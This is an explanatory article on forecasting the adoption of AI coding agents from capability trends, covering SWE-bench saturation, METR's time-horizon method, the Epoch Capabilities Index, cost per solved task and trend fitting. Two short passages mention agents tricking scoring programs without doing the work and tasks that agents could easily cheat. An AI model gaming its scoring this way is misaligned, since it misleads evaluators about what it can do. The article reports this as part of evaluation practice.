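# Forecasting the adoption of AI coding models from trends in their capability

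## What does a forecast of coding-AI adoption try to predict?

AI coding models are language models that write and change computer programs. Since 2022 they have gone from completing a programmer's half-typed line to carrying out a whole task and returning the result for review. Forecasters try to predict when people and firms will use these models, how heavily, and how that use will affect jobs and the software market. Many start with capability because researchers have measured it repeatedly for several years. They plot successive models' scores on programming tests and extend the trend to estimate when models will reach a given score. Predicting use from that date takes several more steps, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

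### One task, from request to merged code

A coding agent is an AI model equipped to read files, write and run code, and revise its work over many steps. Microsoft's .NET team maintains a software platform that more than seven million developers use each month. The team has published a detailed account of its work with one such agent, GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent, from May 2025 to March 2026.

A developer on the team had found a bug in the code that decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. If the text contained blank space and the program had set aside only a small block of memory for the result, the decoder could wrongly report that the block was too short. The developer described the bug in an issue on GitHub, where the team keeps its code, and included a way to reproduce the error and a remark on the probable cause. A few minutes later, a colleague assigned the issue to the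 agent.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes what happens after an assignment of this kind. The agent starts on a virtual machine in the cloud, looks for the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and saves its changes as commits, which are small, reversible bundles of edits. It collects the commits in a pull request, a proposal to change the project's main code. People then review the proposal, ask for revisions, and merge it (accept it into the main code) or close it.

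In the Base64 case, the agent found where a single conditional block was missing, wrote it and added a few tests. Reviewers asked for more tests, the agent supplied them, and the team merged the change. The developer who had reported the bug later noticed other variations of it, reopened the issue and submitted another pull request. The agent's fix was correct and remained unchanged, but it covered only the reported case.

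Anyone counting merged pull requests would record this as one success for the agent, even though people had to notice the bug, describe it well, check the fix and finish the work.

### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so that researchers can compare models. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the best-known benchmark for this type of work. A model receives the text of a real GitHub issue and the complete codebase, and it must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. A program applies the patch and runs the project's tests. If all the relevant tests pass, the model has solved the task.

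*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how the builders of SWE-bench made its tasks. They took merged pull requests from popular open-source projects and kept those that linked to an issue and changed the tests. They then ran the tests, which had to fail before the human fix and pass after it. Later variants cover other programming languages, visual interfaces and new features, and one, SWE-bench Verified, has more reliable tasks. A score of 60% means that the model's patches passed the tests on 60% of the tasks, but it doesn't show whether anybody would want those patches.

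### The chain from capability to market effect

In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) split the argument about coding agents into "links that can fail separately" and name the evidence that would count against each one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan makes a similar split for AI in general, in which benchmarks measure new methods, studies of users' productivity measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the slower adaptation of organisations. For coding, it helps to separate six quantities.

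Capability on tests is a score on SWE-bench or a similar benchmark. On the evidence so far, reliability in real work is lower. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have declined to merge roughly half, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their own decisions. The finding is a reason not to read scores literally, but it does not set a limit on what an agent could do with a reviewer's help, because the agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt and no feedback.

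Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Four-fifths of software developers say they use an AI coding tool, according to a Stack Overflow figure in The Economist's *Will anybody use AI as much as coders?*. Intensity of use is how much of their work they do with it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Google's chief executive said AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from a little over a quarter in late 2024. The two measures can differ widely. In older American figures that Narayanan cites, 40% of adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

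Output is the finished software. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that those who had taken up every type of AI coding tool made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install. Pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage of work that appears in the final output, was therefore about a sixth. Code review is one bottleneck. A Microsoft engineer opened nine pull requests by phone around a single flight and estimated that they created five to nine hours of reviewing for colleagues.

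The last link is the effect on jobs and purchases, where the evidence in Malo and colleagues is mixed. In a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying software at least once because coding agents let its own staff build what it needed. Over roughly the same period, however, the share of American software investment spent on packaged software rose from 46.3% in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. Job postings for software developers have risen 16% since January 2025 but remain far below their early 2022 level.

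### Right about one link, wrong about the next

Forecasters have already made this kind of mistake. In a survey by the group AI Digest, they predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. About half the questions concerned benchmarks and the rest concerned real-world effects such as revenue, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters as a group were about right on the benchmarks and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They badly underestimated revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the leading companies' combined revenue at about twice the predicted sum. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their own forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about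 revenue.

Revenue depends on how many people pay, how much each one uses and the price, and a test score measures none of these. The revenue figures also cover AI of every kind, though The Economist cites an estimate that coding brought in over half of the recurring revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026.

Spending exceeded expectations in that case, but forecasts of later steps in the chain can easily be too high. If a forecaster had correctly predicted the 180% rise in commits that Demirer and colleagues found, and had assumed that releases would rise by the same percentage, the predicted rise in releases would have been six times too large. A forecast that new apps would increase total use would also have been wrong. The same researchers found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use in any of them. A forecaster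 therefore cannot correct the whole chain with one rule, such as "adoption is always slower than you think".

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time, *d*, is the time it takes to double, and a quantity that starts at *N* reaches *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after time *t*. Suppose models can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the length of task they can complete doubles every four months. It reaches two hours after four months, eight hours after a year and 64 hours after two years. If it doubled every six months instead, it would reach only 16 hours after two years.

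A small error in the doubling time affects the forecast date less than the forecast level. Going from one hour to 64 takes six doublings, which means two years if each takes four months and three years if each takes six. Confusing the two rates makes the forecast level after two years wrong by a factor of four, but the date wrong by a year. Malo and colleagues estimate that the actual time horizon of leading agents, the task length they complete half the time, has doubled every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold per year.

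Adoption cannot grow like this for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. It usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and then levelling off. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each period. The table compares adoption when the share of users doubles each period with adoption when the ratio of users to non-users doubles.

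| Period | Share doubles | Ratio of users to non-users doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 24% | 20% |
| 4 | 48% | 33% |
| 5 | 96% | 50% |
| 6 | impossible | 67% |
| 7 | impossible | 80% |
| 8 | impossible | 89% |

For the first few periods the columns are nearly the same, and real data are noisy enough to hide the difference. A forecaster therefore can learn little from early figures about where the curve will bend or where it will level off, which may be well below 100%. More elaborate curves have the same problem, including the Bass model, which adds people who take up a technology independently of its existing users. The forecast also depends on which quantity is measured. The share of developers who use coding tools, at four-fifths, must be near the top of its S-curve, while the amount of work each developer hands over may still be near the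 bottom. Test scores also have a maximum, so they may flatten only because models are close to it, even if the models are still improving.

### Arrival plus lag

The simplest forecast of adoption has two terms:

adoption date = date the capability arrives + adoption lag

The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and reaching a stated level of adoption. For example, a coding model might count as usable once it can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a skilled person a month. Malo and colleagues extend the recent trend and estimate that models will reach this capability in September 2027. If the adoption lag is 18 months, they would reach the stated level of adoption in March 2029.

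But succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that people rely on. With a standard of 80% success, the same paper's extrapolation gives September 2028 from the recent trend and August 2030 from a slower, longer-run one. The choice of standard and trend can therefore move the date by almost three years, even before considering the lag. The paper declines to treat these dates as forecasts of what customers will do, which seems right.

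In practice no single threshold exists. Microsoft's team merged 84.7% of the agent's completed pull requests for removing old code, compared with 54.5% of those for improving performance. Results also varied within a single day. On one Saturday in October 2025, the agent found an obscure bug and fixed it with one line, which a person needed five minutes to review. The same day, it made more than 20 commits trying to change a cryptographic function, and the team eventually closed the pull request.

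A better formula assigns each kind of work its own arrival date and its own lag. Adoption at a given time is then the share of work for which arrival plus lag has already passed. For example, a firm might have three equal blocks of programming work, for which agents become good enough in 2025, 2026 and 2028. If the firm takes a year to change its habits each time, agents do a third of the work in 2026, two-thirds in 2027 and all of it in 2029. The "adoption date" could be any of those years, depending on what share of the work counts as adoption.

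Coding tools have also changed as they spread, which the formula does not account for. Demirer and colleagues distinguish autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, from agents that edit code under a developer's supervision and agents that work alone, both of which arrived in 2025. The estimated gain in commits was 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added supervised agents, and 180% with all three. Adopting AI in 2022 therefore meant something rather different from adopting it in 2026, and a lag measured for autocomplete may not be a good estimate of the lag for agents.

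Users also help make a tool usable. When Microsoft's team began, the agent had no instructions for building the project and a firewall kept it from downloading what the build needed, so it proposed code it could not compile. Its success rate was 38.1% before the team's first changes to this setup and 69% afterwards. The team credits preparation rather than better models. The early sample was small and the team also got better at choosing tasks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction is believable. Some of the agent's apparent arrival as a usable tool therefore came from people using it during the lag and fixing what got in its way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) documents a similar delay at a company whose management had called for output to double. Merged pull requests per person approached that level only ten months after the announcement, and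 the gains grew with each developer's use.

### Why coding is the usual test case

Most discussions of AI adoption start with coding, partly because it was the first field to adopt AI widely. The Economist gives four reasons for this early adoption. Programmers have published huge amounts of code on the internet, which in some cases makes up almost a fifth of a model's training data. Software tests can check the output automatically, which catches errors before they do damage and provides a training signal. The work involves little human interaction, and most of the information it requires is already in the codebase or connected systems. Finally, software engineers are used to changing their tools and try new ones without waiting for a manager. The programmers who build coding agents can also test each version on their own work and fix what annoys them.

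Another reason is that software production is easier to measure than work in most other occupations. GitHub keeps a dated record of commits, pull requests and releases, so researchers can follow a gain from one stage of production to the next.

These advantages make coding a risky guide to other work, since they speed up several steps toward adoption at once. Nobody publishes contract negotiations or customer complaints in the same quantity as code, and no automatic test can establish whether an angry caller went away satisfied. Call-centre staff tend to wait for their employers to introduce a tool, and lawyers and bankers have to consider regulators. The difference shows in sales. By The Economist's figures, three makers of legal AI tools roughly doubled their combined recurring revenue in a year, to $1 billion, while four coding start-ups went from about $800 million in June 2025 to $6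 billion about fourteen months later. AI companies are trying to close the gap with synthetic training data and by sending engineers to work in customers' offices, and they may succeed. Until they do, coding is better evidence of how fast adoption can go when there are few obstacles than of how fast it will go elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

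Radiology is the standard example of a capability forecast that misled people about an occupation. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan points out that this growth does not seem to be due to any particular skill at which radiologists still outperform AI.

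## How are coding models of different years put on one scale?

To extend a trend in coding capability, a forecaster needs scores for models from several years on the same scale. Ordinary benchmarks rarely provide these, because a test that challenged 2023 models is too easy for 2026 models, and most 2023 models would have scored near zero on a test written for 2026. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, converts test results into human working time. Epoch AI, another research group, uses statistics to link many benchmarks. Neither scale includes the cost of a model's work, so some researchers also track the cost per solved task.

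### How SWE-bench Verified saturated

A benchmark can compare two models only while both score in its middle range. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that two models of different ability can both score 0% or both score 100%. Models now improve so quickly that their scores stay in the middle range only briefly.

The highest score a model can realistically get on a benchmark is often below 100%. The usual example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that scores rose from 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small may be noise. MMLU is therefore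 saturated, meaning that models solve so much of the test that their scores no longer distinguish them.

The same thing happened to SWE-bench Verified in about eighteen months. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a version of SWE-bench from which it had tried to remove tasks that no model could complete. AI companies soon reported scores on it with nearly every release. Then the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It examined the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that wrote correct code every time could have scored only around 84%.

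Contamination inflates scores. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so a model may have seen the problems and their solutions in training, in which case its score partly reflects memory. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). A record score on Verified is now weak evidence that a model is better than the one before it.

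Most of the apparent slowdown on this benchmark was probably due to the test rather than the models. According to Lee, over roughly the same months METR's estimate of the length of task the leading model could complete rose from about three hours to about twelve, though the second figure is very uncertain. A forecaster who had watched only this benchmark would have concluded that progress was slowing.

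### METR's method, step by step

METR begins with tasks that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. One of the short tasks is to look up a fact. One of the longest is to fix the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

People then attempt the tasks while being timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the task would count as a two-hour task, because the cube root of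 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. Staff adjust this setup on a few practice tasks, then run the model six times on each test task, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. They also look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

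The result is a long list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time. METR fits a logistic curve to this list, the same S-shape that describes adoption, except that this one falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The difference log₂ *H* − log₂ *t* is the number of times *t* must double to reach *H*. If *t* equals *H*, that number is zero and the formula gives one half.

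If *H* is four hours and *b* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which P equals 0.8. At that length, exp(−*b*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)) equals 0.25, so *b*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Four hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes, so the model completes tasks of that length with 80% probability. The table also includes a second model with the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve.

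| Human time for the task | Success if *b* = 0.6 | Success if *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 83% |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 69% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 60% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 40% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 31% |

The flatter model has an 80% horizon of only about 22 minutes. Real models can also differ in this way. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These estimates imply a *b* of about 0.4. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. A forecaster who thinks firms will hand over work only when agents are fairly reliable would have seen much less progress in that release than one who looked only at the 50%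 horizon.

Even an 80% success rate is a modest standard, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be a little over one minute in the worked example. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate.

### What a four-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long those tasks take people, not by how long the agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. An agent with a four-hour horizon might therefore need well under an hour for a task that takes a person four hours. Running all night on a task that a person could do in ten minutes would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

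METR does not count a task as longer because it is repeated. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

METR's contractors start out not knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who maintains the code every day might need much less time.

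An agent that "succeeds half the time" on tasks of a given length solves some of them on every run, fails others on every run, and has mixed results on the rest. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated runs were independent. Running an agent a seventh or eighth time on the same task therefore adds little information. More precise estimates require more tasks, which are expensive to make.

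### The task suites of 2025 and 2026

METR published its original suite of 170 tasks in March 2025. To cover models as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, it had to include some extremely easy tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a set of 66 single steps from a software developer's day, each of which takes a person one to 30 seconds. The HCAST collection supplied longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench supplied research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

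The second version, Time Horizon 1.1, followed in January 2026 with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing or an agent could easily cheat the scoring. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have times based on people completing the task, and the other times are estimates.

The new suite changed the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new values lay within the old margins of error, but together they shortened the doubling time of the trend since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. A horizon therefore depends on the suite as well as the model, and a trend that combines estimates from two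 suites can change slope where the suite changes.

When METR changed its tasks, it also switched to different testing software. To measure the effect of the switch, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with the old and 164 with the new. These differences were small compared with the margins of error, though two of the five models scored significantly higher with the old software. The software can evidently affect the result, but the change of tasks mattered more.

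By spring 2026 the best models were solving many of the longest tasks, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it responded with a longer suite, TH2, and a new capability index, the MCI, published in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, but notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

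The timings have become less reliable as the tasks have become longer. Six of the 14 longest tasks in the first suite had times measured from people doing them, compared with five of the 31 longest in the second. The reasons are largely practical. Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour. Few experienced programmers would be willing to leave their jobs for a month to do it.

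*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much errors in the human times could matter. METR's calculation treats each time as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty widened the margins of error on the horizons by only 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is longer than the successful times alone suggest. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope, but this possibility is untested.

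### Why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 5 to 66 hours.

The method needs tasks that a model solves more than half the time, which set a lower bound on its time horizon, and tasks that it solves less than half the time, which set an upper bound. For Opus 4.6, METR had plenty of the first kind but few of the second. According to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

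METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping. It draws a new list of tasks at random from its own, with some tasks appearing twice and others not at all, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times. If a draw omits several of the hard tasks that the model failed, few failures are left to lower the curve, so it crosses 50% beyond the length of the longest task in the suite. The upper limit could therefore reach 66 hours even though no task took a person much more than 30.

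METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, which probably explains why Becker's figure was higher than 12 hours. Scores bunch together near the top when an ordinary benchmark saturates, but METR's estimates spread out when its suite does, so the problem is visible in the interval.

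The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The estimate therefore showed that Opus 4.6 was very capable, but it was too imprecise to show whether progress had sped up that winter.

### Is one doubling always the same size?

Lee calculates that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about three hours, could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, with a horizon of about two seconds, which is a little over 12 doublings. Treating these doublings as equal steps assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. METR's formula contains this assumption, because each doubling of *t* lowers *b*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*) by *b*, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

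In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's own data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data, constrained so that longer tasks never became easier. All the models shared this curve, which converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. In the fuller of their two versions, each task also had its own difficulty, so two 20-minute tasks could differ.

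The conversion curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between two minutes and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, the time a task takes a human barely predicts whether an AI will succeed. A model that solves half of the three-minute tasks needs to improve only slightly to solve half of the 30-minute ones, which would increase its horizon tenfold, or by 3.3 doublings. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but requires a much larger improvement.

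Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flat stretch was just an accident of curve-fitting by fitting each version to four-fifths of the task families (groups of related tasks) and predicting the results on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had predicted every family. Both of their versions did better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's original margins of error. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the pooled results.

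The amount of progress in one doubling therefore varies. METR's chart showed nearly two doublings as models' horizons rose from four minutes to fifteen, but the re-analysis suggests that their chances of success changed rather little on tasks of any length. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction affects the history of the trend more than its latest 50% horizons. An 80% horizon may need more care, because the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 lies inside the flat stretch, where a small change in success rates can move it a long way.

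The re-analysis also produced an ability score for each model, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how models' ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. The fitting does not use release dates, so the method could not have produced the trend by itself.

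The conversion is hardest to trust beyond 30 hours, where the 228 tasks end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line should stay straight there. It might flatten again, in which case horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement, or it might steepen. Malo and colleagues extend the trend into this range when they project month-long tasks for September 2027. Human time can also be a poor measure for other kinds of work. METR found that it correlated only weakly with AI success in video understanding, and a separate study found that it had low predictive power across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

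### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks, without using human timings. It relies on item-response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The idea is to estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A common formula is:

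expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

An invented example, with *a* set to 1 throughout, shows how this connects models that never took the same test. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a medium one, so the medium benchmark must be 1.39 units more difficult. A newer model scores 50% on the medium benchmark and 20% on a hard one, so the hard one must be another 1.39 units more difficult. If the newest model then scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it must be 2.77 units more capable than the old model. The newer model links the other two because it shares a benchmark with each. In practice, many models and benchmarks overlap, so the estimates depend much less on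 any single score.

These units have no natural zero or size, so Epoch AI fixes them with two reference models, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between the two models, so a model at 160 is ahead of GPT-5 by half as much as GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the scale has no natural zero, it would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because 150 is 15% more than 130.

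A straight line in capability and an exponential in task length can describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues find that capability, as measured by the ECI, has risen linearly, while METR's horizons grow exponentially. The two formulas have the same form, with *C* in the place of log₂ *H* and *D* in the place of log₂ *t*. If log₂ *H* rises by the same amount every year, *H* multiplies by the same factor every year. The ECI's straight line is therefore not evidence of slower progress.

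The scales differ more in what they include. METR's horizon covers mostly software and related technical work, in a unit that people can picture. The ECI draws on coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. That breadth gives it a longer history and keeps any single saturated test from stalling it, since Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. But a model can gain points by improving at mathematics without improving at programming. A manager also can't tell from a score of 160 which jobs the model could take on, so anyone forecasting adoption from the ECI must first find out which scores correspond to which kinds of work.

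Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. A higher benchmark score is reasonable evidence that one model is better than another, but it cannot show how much better, because a small difference in score might reflect a huge difference in ability or almost none. Judging whether progress is accelerating, for example, requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal gains. The flat stretch in METR's data is an example of this problem, and the ECI's equal steps also depend on its formula and choice of benchmarks.

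The ranking of models looks more reliable than the distances between them. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, repeated part of its analysis with a rival index, and the results for its two main hypotheses kept the same direction. If past progress on such a scale has been steady, forecasters can use it to estimate when models will pass a level that forecasters can already recognise. The scale gives much weaker support to a claim that next year's model will be twice as good.

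### Cost per solved task

A score also leaves out what the model spent to achieve it. Two agents might both solve 60% of a benchmark, one for a dollar per task and the other for fifty. For a firm deciding whether to use an agent, that difference could matter more than several points of score. The basic calculation is:

cost per solved task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that succeed

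If an agent's attempt costs $20, checking it costs $30 and half the attempts succeed, each solved task costs $100. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, a person would cost $600 for a 12-hour task, six times as much as the agent, but only $50 for a one-hour task, half as much as the agent. Benchmark results usually include only the cost of the attempts, since a program checks them for almost nothing. In this example, that would give $40 per solved task.

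The formula gives an average over many tasks, so it can mislead about any particular one. Agents tend to either succeed every time or fail every time on a given task, so a firm can't rely on a second attempt to succeed where the first failed. GPT-5 never solved a third of the tasks, and more attempts at those would have raised the bill without producing a solution.

Some benchmarks have no clear point at which a task is solved. In Vibe Code Bench, one of the sources Malo and colleagues use, models build complete web applications from short descriptions, with up to five hours or 1,000 turns for each. An application earns credit for each test of its interface in which at least 90% of the steps work, and the overall score averages these results. Researchers can compare cost with score, but two applications that each pass 70% of their tests may need very different amounts of repair to be usable.

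The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure that METR has proposed for open-ended work. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is better value only on budgets below that level. The measure reflects a pattern in earlier tests, where agents handled small, cheap jobs efficiently but fell behind people as budgets and difficulty grew.

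METR estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR calculated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

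METR stresses that the cost of the human work is very uncertain, partly because contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Savings were also unusually hard to find in this contest, since volunteers had already cut the original training time by more than 95%. Models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have since replaced the ones in the test, so the $3,300 estimate of what agents can do is out of date. It still shows how a model with a horizon of many hours on well-defined tasks could be worth only a few thousand dollars of effort on a problem that experts had already worked on for two years.

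## How is a capability trend extended, and how well have past extensions done?

Forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizons, a dated list of task lengths, by fitting a line through the list and continuing it past the last date. Most disagreements are about which models to include and whether to keep the line straight.

### Fitting the line

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so forecasters fit the line to their logarithms. In base 2, each doubling adds one, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line:

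log₂ *H* = *a* + *t*/*d*

*H* is the horizon of a model released at time *t*, *a* sets the height of the line, and *d* is the doubling time. Regression finds the *a* and *d* that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the models and the line. Four of the models Lee lists are enough to show how this works.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | log₂ of the horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
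| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 9.5 |

The best line through these points has a doubling time of about 4.8 months (0.21 doublings a month). In February 2026 the line reaches only eight hours, which is below Claude Opus 4.6. Removing one old model, GPT-4, shortens the doubling time by almost a third, to 3.4 months.

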